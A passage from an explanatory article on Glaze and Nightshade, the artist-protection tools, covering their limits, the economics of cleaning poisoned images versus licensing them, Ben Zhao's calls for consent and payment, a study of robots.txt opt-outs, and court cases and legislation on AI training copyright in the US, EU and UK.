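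On its University of Chicago page, the lab tells artists that cropping, compressing or adding noise to a picture does not break Glaze, but it also warns that Glaze is not permanent. An artist who reads only the first half of the page could become overconfident. Hönig and colleagues found that added noise alone significantly weakened the tools they tested, and they noted that none of the tools lets artists check how vulnerable their own work is.

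The harm from overconfidence depends on what the artist would have done without the tool. Artists who have to post pictures to find customers would have posted them anyway, so a weak tool wastes some of their time and leaves a few visible marks but exposes nothing new. The critics' argument applies to artists who would have kept their work offline. There may be many of them, since more than half of the artists with work online in the lab's 2023 survey had cut back on sharing it or expected to. Zhao counts artists who feel able to post again as successes, but the critics worry about these same artists because their work would be exposed if the protection failed.

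### Is cleaning cheaper than licensing?

Whether Nightshade pushes companies towards buying licences depends on how much it costs to clean the pictures. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose 5% of the pictures a company wants carry Nightshade, and a licence costs $1 per picture. Instead of buying licences, the company can spend $50,000 to build a system that detects and removes Nightshade. Checking a picture then costs a tenth of a cent, and cleaning a poisoned one costs two cents.

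| Illustrative cost | 1 million pictures | 100 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Checking every picture | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Cleaning the poisoned 5% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total for cleaning** | **$52,000** | **$250,000** |
| **Total for licensing** | **$1 million** | **$100 million** |

To compete with cleaning, a licence would have to cost about five cents per picture for the smaller collection and a quarter of a cent for the larger one. These prices would not rise much if more artists used Nightshade. Even if all of the first million pictures carried it, cleaning would cost only $71,000.

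The table leaves out the damage from any poison the company misses, which could still deter it. If a ruined training run would cost $10 million and the company thinks there is a 10% chance of one, the expected loss is $1 million, which makes licensing a million pictures slightly cheaper than cleaning them. If the company puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss falls to $100,000, and cleaning is again far cheaper. Nightshade therefore deters companies mainly when they doubt that cleaning works, and a detector as accurate as LightShed removes most of that doubt. A company can also avoid the poison by training on pictures it scraped before Nightshade existed, although it would then miss everything artists have made since.

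Cleaning a picture does not remove a legal obligation to pay for it. If the company in this example owed artists $1 for every picture it took without permission, scraping and cleaning would cost more than licensing, however well the cleaning worked.

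## The consent and compensation rules Zhao wants, and how far the law has come

Zhao wants AI companies to ask artists before training on their work, and to pay them for it. He has stated this principle many times but said little about how it should work. In July 2023 ArtCenter, a design college in California, ran a magazine article on generative AI called "Adapt or Die". Zhao complained in a letter, printed in Dot Magazine's *A response to 'Adapt or Die' and a statement by the author* (2023), that companies were training on artists' work "without consent, without compensation". He also told Dang that companies use people's work "without consent or credit", which adds attribution to his complaints. In both cases, he did not specify a price, who should collect the money or what would count as consent.

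He went further in May 2024, when he told two committees of the California State Assembly that his tools were not enough. "We need regulations", he said, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Arts, Entertainment, Sports, and Tourism* (2024). He said the ethical way to license a performer's likeness is to negotiate consent and "proper compensation", but warned that beginners have almost no bargaining power. A film extra, for example, may have to sign away their likeness for ever or lose the job.

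Zhao sees the same problem with training data. He told Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast, that AI companies were pressing small websites to accept a nominal fee or have their data taken for nothing. He therefore doesn't consider a signed licence enough if the owner had no real choice.

In her testimony to the US Senate, Karla Ortiz (2023) called for a more specific rule, an opt-in under which companies could train only on the work of artists who had agreed. Zhao's criticism of opt-outs points towards the same rule.

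### How artists might be paid

Zhao's most concrete idea about payment came at the 2022 town hall, where he suggested sharing profits with artists based on how much of their work a model had used. Chicago magazine quotes him describing this as "a more cooperative role with the model". The companies would have to cooperate, because only they know what they trained on.

How much an artist received would depend heavily on the payment formula. Suppose a company divided $100 million equally among the 5 billion images in LAION-5B. Each image would earn two cents, so 50 paintings by Kelly McKernan would earn $1. If the company instead paid one cent each time a user put an artist's name in a prompt, Greg Rutkowski's 150,000 prompts a month would earn him $1,500 a month. But that formula would pay nothing to artists whose names nobody types, even though the model learned from their pictures too.

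### Why Zhao distrusts opt-outs

Zhao told the California committees that opt-outs are "unenforceable and unverifiable". Researchers can use a method called membership inference to estimate whether a model was trained on a particular picture, but they cannot prove it, and the problem gets harder as models grow. A company can therefore accept an artist's opt-out and train on the work anyway. Large companies risk their reputations if they do this, but small ones can ignore opt-outs. He told Big Brains that opt-out lists were a "mirage of consent". In Marketplace's *The “poison pill” that protects artists’ work from AI scraping*, he said artists could only hope that companies were "kind enough to respect it".

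An opt-in has the same weakness, since a company that ignores a refusal can also ignore a missing permission. But under an opt-in, the company has to justify its use of each picture, and a court could ask to see the licence. Under an opt-out, the artist has to find every company and opt out. Either rule works much better if companies must disclose what they trained on.

Zhao and Shan also co-wrote *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a study of opt-outs in practice. It examined robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can ask crawlers, the programs that scrape the web, to stay away, though crawlers do not have to obey it.

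The team surveyed 203 artists, over half of them in North America. More than 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 83% who had taken steps against AI, 71% used Glaze. The team recruited through artists' networks, so Glaze may be less common among artists in general.

Few artists could use robots.txt even if they knew about it. The team looked at 1,182 artists' websites, more than three-quarters of which used one of eight hosting services. Of those eight, only the paid version of Wix let artists edit the file, and none of the artists who used it had done so. Squarespace offered a simple setting to turn away AI crawlers, but only 17% of its artists had switched it on.

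The large companies' crawlers complied more often than Zhao's criticism might suggest. The team set up two websites with robots.txt files that barred AI crawlers, then monitored them for six months, until March 2025. Nine crawlers visited without prompting from the team, and seven obeyed the file, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta. ByteDance's crawler read the file but scraped the site anyway. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, did not check the file on its one visit but obeyed it in a separate test. Among smaller operators, only one of 23 third-party crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants obeyed.

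This experiment measured whether crawlers visited a site, not whether companies trained on its contents. A crawler that obeys robots.txt on an artist's website may still find the same picture on a social network, because the file covers only the site it belongs to.

Big publishers have gained more from robots.txt than artists have. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular websites removed their explicit restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. These publishers could withhold a large archive until OpenAI paid for it, but one illustrator's portfolio is worth too little to an AI company for the same tactic to work.

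### What American courts have decided

The main legal question in the United States is whether training counts as fair use. Courts decide this by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market.

Developers argue that a model learns general patterns from pictures rather than reselling them, so training has a new, "transformative" purpose. They rely on earlier rulings that let Google scan whole books to make them searchable and let search engines copy images. They also argue that copyright does not protect artists from new works that compete with theirs without copying them. In Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues more broadly that fair use gave "breathing room" to inventions such as the video recorder, and that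 heavy liability could stunt AI.

Zhao heard a similar argument at the California hearing from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the chairs, who suggested that training a model was slightly like a screenwriter learning by reading screenplays. He replied that a model can compete with the original artist "at a million times the speed" and flood the internet before the artist finishes another painting.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California disagreed about whether this kind of competition matters, according to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is*. The judge in the Anthropic case rejected the argument, while the judge in the Meta case accepted it in principle but found that the plaintiffs had not shown any such harm. The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026.

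| Case | Position | What creators gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (books) | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | Payment for pirated books |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (books) | Training was fair use on the evidence presented | None |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (legal texts) | An appeal court rejected fair use | Consent, because the copying needed permission |
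| *Andersen v. Stability AI* (art) | No ruling yet on fair use | None so far |

Anthropic settled the first case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026). The settlement offers artists little precedent. As Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026) explains, the judge objected to how Anthropic had obtained and kept the books. Image companies mostly scraped pictures that artists had posted publicly, so the same argument may not help artists.

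The Ross ruling, issued on 29 September 2026, is more encouraging for Zhao. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling's reasoning threatens image and text generators too. But Ross had made a search tool for lawyers that returned passages from court opinions, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). A court could rule differently on a model that produces new pictures.

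Mills reads the ruling as excluding fair use wherever a market in training licences exists or is emerging. If other courts agreed, Nightshade could strengthen artists' legal position by pushing companies to buy licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in a brief against OpenAI that such markets already exist and that courts should count harm to them. Developers reply that this is circular, because a company owes a licence fee only if the law already requires a licence. Both judges in the 2025 book cases accepted a version of that reply.

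*Andersen*, the lawsuit by Ortiz and two other artists, matters most for illustrators. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their main copyright claims proceed, with a trial set for September 2026, according to NYU JIPEL, a law journal. The case now has no trial date. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the date of the next major hearing as 29 September 2027, four and a half years after Glaze came out. The judge could then decide some or all of the claims without a trial. The artists' first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. After *Kadrey*, evidence of lost sales could be important, but so far artists have mostly offered testimony.

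Other cases may produce rulings sooner. A fair use hearing in a music publishers' suit was scheduled for 21 October 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*. The technology industry group CCIA, in *AI and Copyrights* (2026), calls the combined lawsuits against OpenAI the most important opportunity yet to resolve the fair use question. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported on 5 November that the question remained unsettled.

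### Bills and rules in the US, the EU and the UK

The US Copyright Office said in a May 2025 report that some kinds of training may be fair use and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Office's report advises courts and Congress, and gives artists no new right to consent, payment or disclosure. It recommended letting the market for licences develop without government intervention for now.

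Bills in Congress would go further. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch introduced in November 2024, would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their work. It would not require developers to get consent or pay. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025 would require consent before training and let owners sue for damages. That bill is much closer to what Zhao and Ortiz want.

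States have moved faster, but mostly on issues other than training on artists' work. Zhao told Big Brains in 2024 that he was excited by the states' progress. He mentioned Tennessee's ELVIS Act and said he had testified to Illinois legislators in November 2023. The Tennessee law protects people's voices and likenesses, and the Illinois bills did much the same, according to the Recording Academy. These laws give singers and actors a right to consent, but do not stop a company from training on an illustrator's pictures. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, which gives artists some information about what was used.

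The European Union uses an opt-out. Its 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, and the AI Act requires companies to respect those reservations and publish a summary of their training data. Artists therefore get limited consent and some disclosure, but no right to payment unless a company agrees to pay for permission it needs. Liu and colleagues note that the Act does not specify how owners should opt out, and that under a draft code of practice, companies would have to obey robots.txt. If robots.txt becomes the standard method, many artists will depend on a file that their hosting service won't let them edit.

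Britain has not adopted any of the three. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out similar to the EU's, which many artists opposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left the question open and required the government to report on it. By the time that report appeared in March 2026, ministers no longer had a preferred option.

British courts have not established the consent and compensation rules Zhao wants. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the picture agency dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, finding that the model did not store Getty's pictures, though it allowed Getty to appeal on that point. Getty won a limited trademark claim over outputs, as Mills's *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings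 and Settlements* (2026) also reports. Trademark law protects the agency's brand but does not require AI companies to get the photographers' consent or pay them.

### Would better law make the tools unnecessary?

Copyright protects an artist's pictures but generally not their style, which makes mimicry hard to challenge in court. The US Copyright Office considered recommending federal protection for style in 2024 and decided against it. A New York judge dismissed, for now, a freelance artist's claims over AI-made book covers because he had not shown that the covers were similar enough to his work, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The companies EVOX sued over its car photos argue that their models' outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

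Film studios are in a stronger position because copyright protects their characters. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* describes an ongoing suit by studios against Midjourney. An illustrator whose work is valued for its distinctive style may have nothing a court can recognise as easily.

A rule requiring companies to license their training data would not stop someone at home from fine-tuning a model trained only on licensed data on 20 of an artist's pictures. Downloading those pictures for training could infringe copyright, even if imitating the style does not. But the artist would have to identify the mimic and pay for a lawsuit, perhaps in another country, and the mimic could claim fair use.

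Suing a website that shares such models might be more practical. In *Andersen*, Orrick allowed a theory that distributing a model amounts to distributing the artists' pictures if the model contains them in some form. If the artists prove this, sites that host style models could face similar claims. The High Court's finding in the Getty case supports the opposite conclusion, at least in Britain.

Better laws could replace Nightshade sooner than Glaze, because a regulator can find and fine companies more easily than individuals who mimic artists' styles. Zhao did not make this distinction when he told Big Brains he hoped legal protections would make both tools "less necessary".

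His team was more cautious in a July 2024 Associated Press story, which ABC News carried as *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*. Shan saw the tools as "leverage" and said regulation and strikes could have a "much more profound, long lasting effect". But the team expected the tools to remain useful even after large American companies changed their behaviour, because smaller developers abroad might not follow.

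Some countries have already made training easier. Liu and colleagues point out that Singapore allows copying for "computational data analysis" and that Japan permits some uses whose purpose is not to enjoy the work itself. The limits of both exceptions are unclear, but a developer in either country might be able to train lawfully on an American artist's pictures without asking or paying, even if the artists win in California.
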